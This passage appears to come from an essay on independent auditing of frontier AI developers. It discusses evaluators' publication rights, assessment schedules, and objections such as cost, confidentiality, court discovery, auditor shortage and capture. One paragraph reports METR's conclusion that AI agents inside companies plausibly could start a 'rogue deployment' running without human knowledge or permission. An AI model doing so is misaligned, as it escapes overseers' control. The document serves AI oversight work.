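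Evaluators also need the right to publish. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove confidential or security-sensitive material, but it couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. OpenAI had much broader rights over METR and Redwood's report. It could have removed any non-public information except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

Some developers might agree to an assessment only if they could stop its publication. Readers would then see only the favourable reports. Requiring developers to announce each assessment when it began would let readers treat a missing report as bad news. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend that developers have no power to block publication.

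An unfavourable report from an evaluator is good evidence that the developer didn't control the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without needing their approval. METR reached a conclusion that no company would have chosen for its own system card. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

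A developer that decides when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare, much as nursing homes brought in extra staff before inspections. Unannounced visits would prevent both problems, but they are hard to organise when evaluators need security clearance and supervision. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

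### Objections to outside checks

Thorough checks are expensive. The Hugging Face investigation cost $400,000 in computing, not counting anyone's time, and developers have to take engineers away from other work to answer questions. But every company that counts as a large developer has revenue above $500 million a year, and $400,000 is less than 0.1% of that. Sampling also limits the cost, because an auditor can check 20 claims without reading a million messages. Cost is a better argument against auditing small developers, which Illinois exempts from its audit requirement.

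Developers worry more about their secrets. An evaluator inside the company may overhear plans or learn training methods that would be valuable to a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants manage similar risks, and developers can insist on company laptops, logged access and notes that stay in the building. The Illinois bill allows such restrictions, but they could go too far. An auditor who can't take notes may struggle to support an unfavourable finding when the developer disputes it.

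A written finding can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators takes on this risk while a less careful competitor avoids it. That is a reason to require assessments of every large developer, but not to keep the findings secret.

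The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so the researchers could assign them at random. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and if they spend more time inside companies, they will have less time to test models before release. Rotation does little when there are only two or three candidates. But even with two organisations, one could repeat a sample of the other's checks. Steady demand from Illinois and elsewhere may also encourage more people to enter the field.

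Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, and may hope to work there. Replacing them often would reduce the problem but lose the knowledge that makes them useful. Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of the findings by others in the evaluators' organisation who don't work at the developer. That organisation may still want the next contract, so a review by a different one would be more convincing.

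The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for optimism about capture. The same audit firms that had passed polluting factories became much more accurate when the factories no longer chose or paid them and someone repeated part of their work. Auditors of AI developers must make harder judgments than whether a reading is above a limit, so back-checks may work less well for AI audits. They should work best on specific claims backed by records, such as how many tests a developer ran and how many the model failed.
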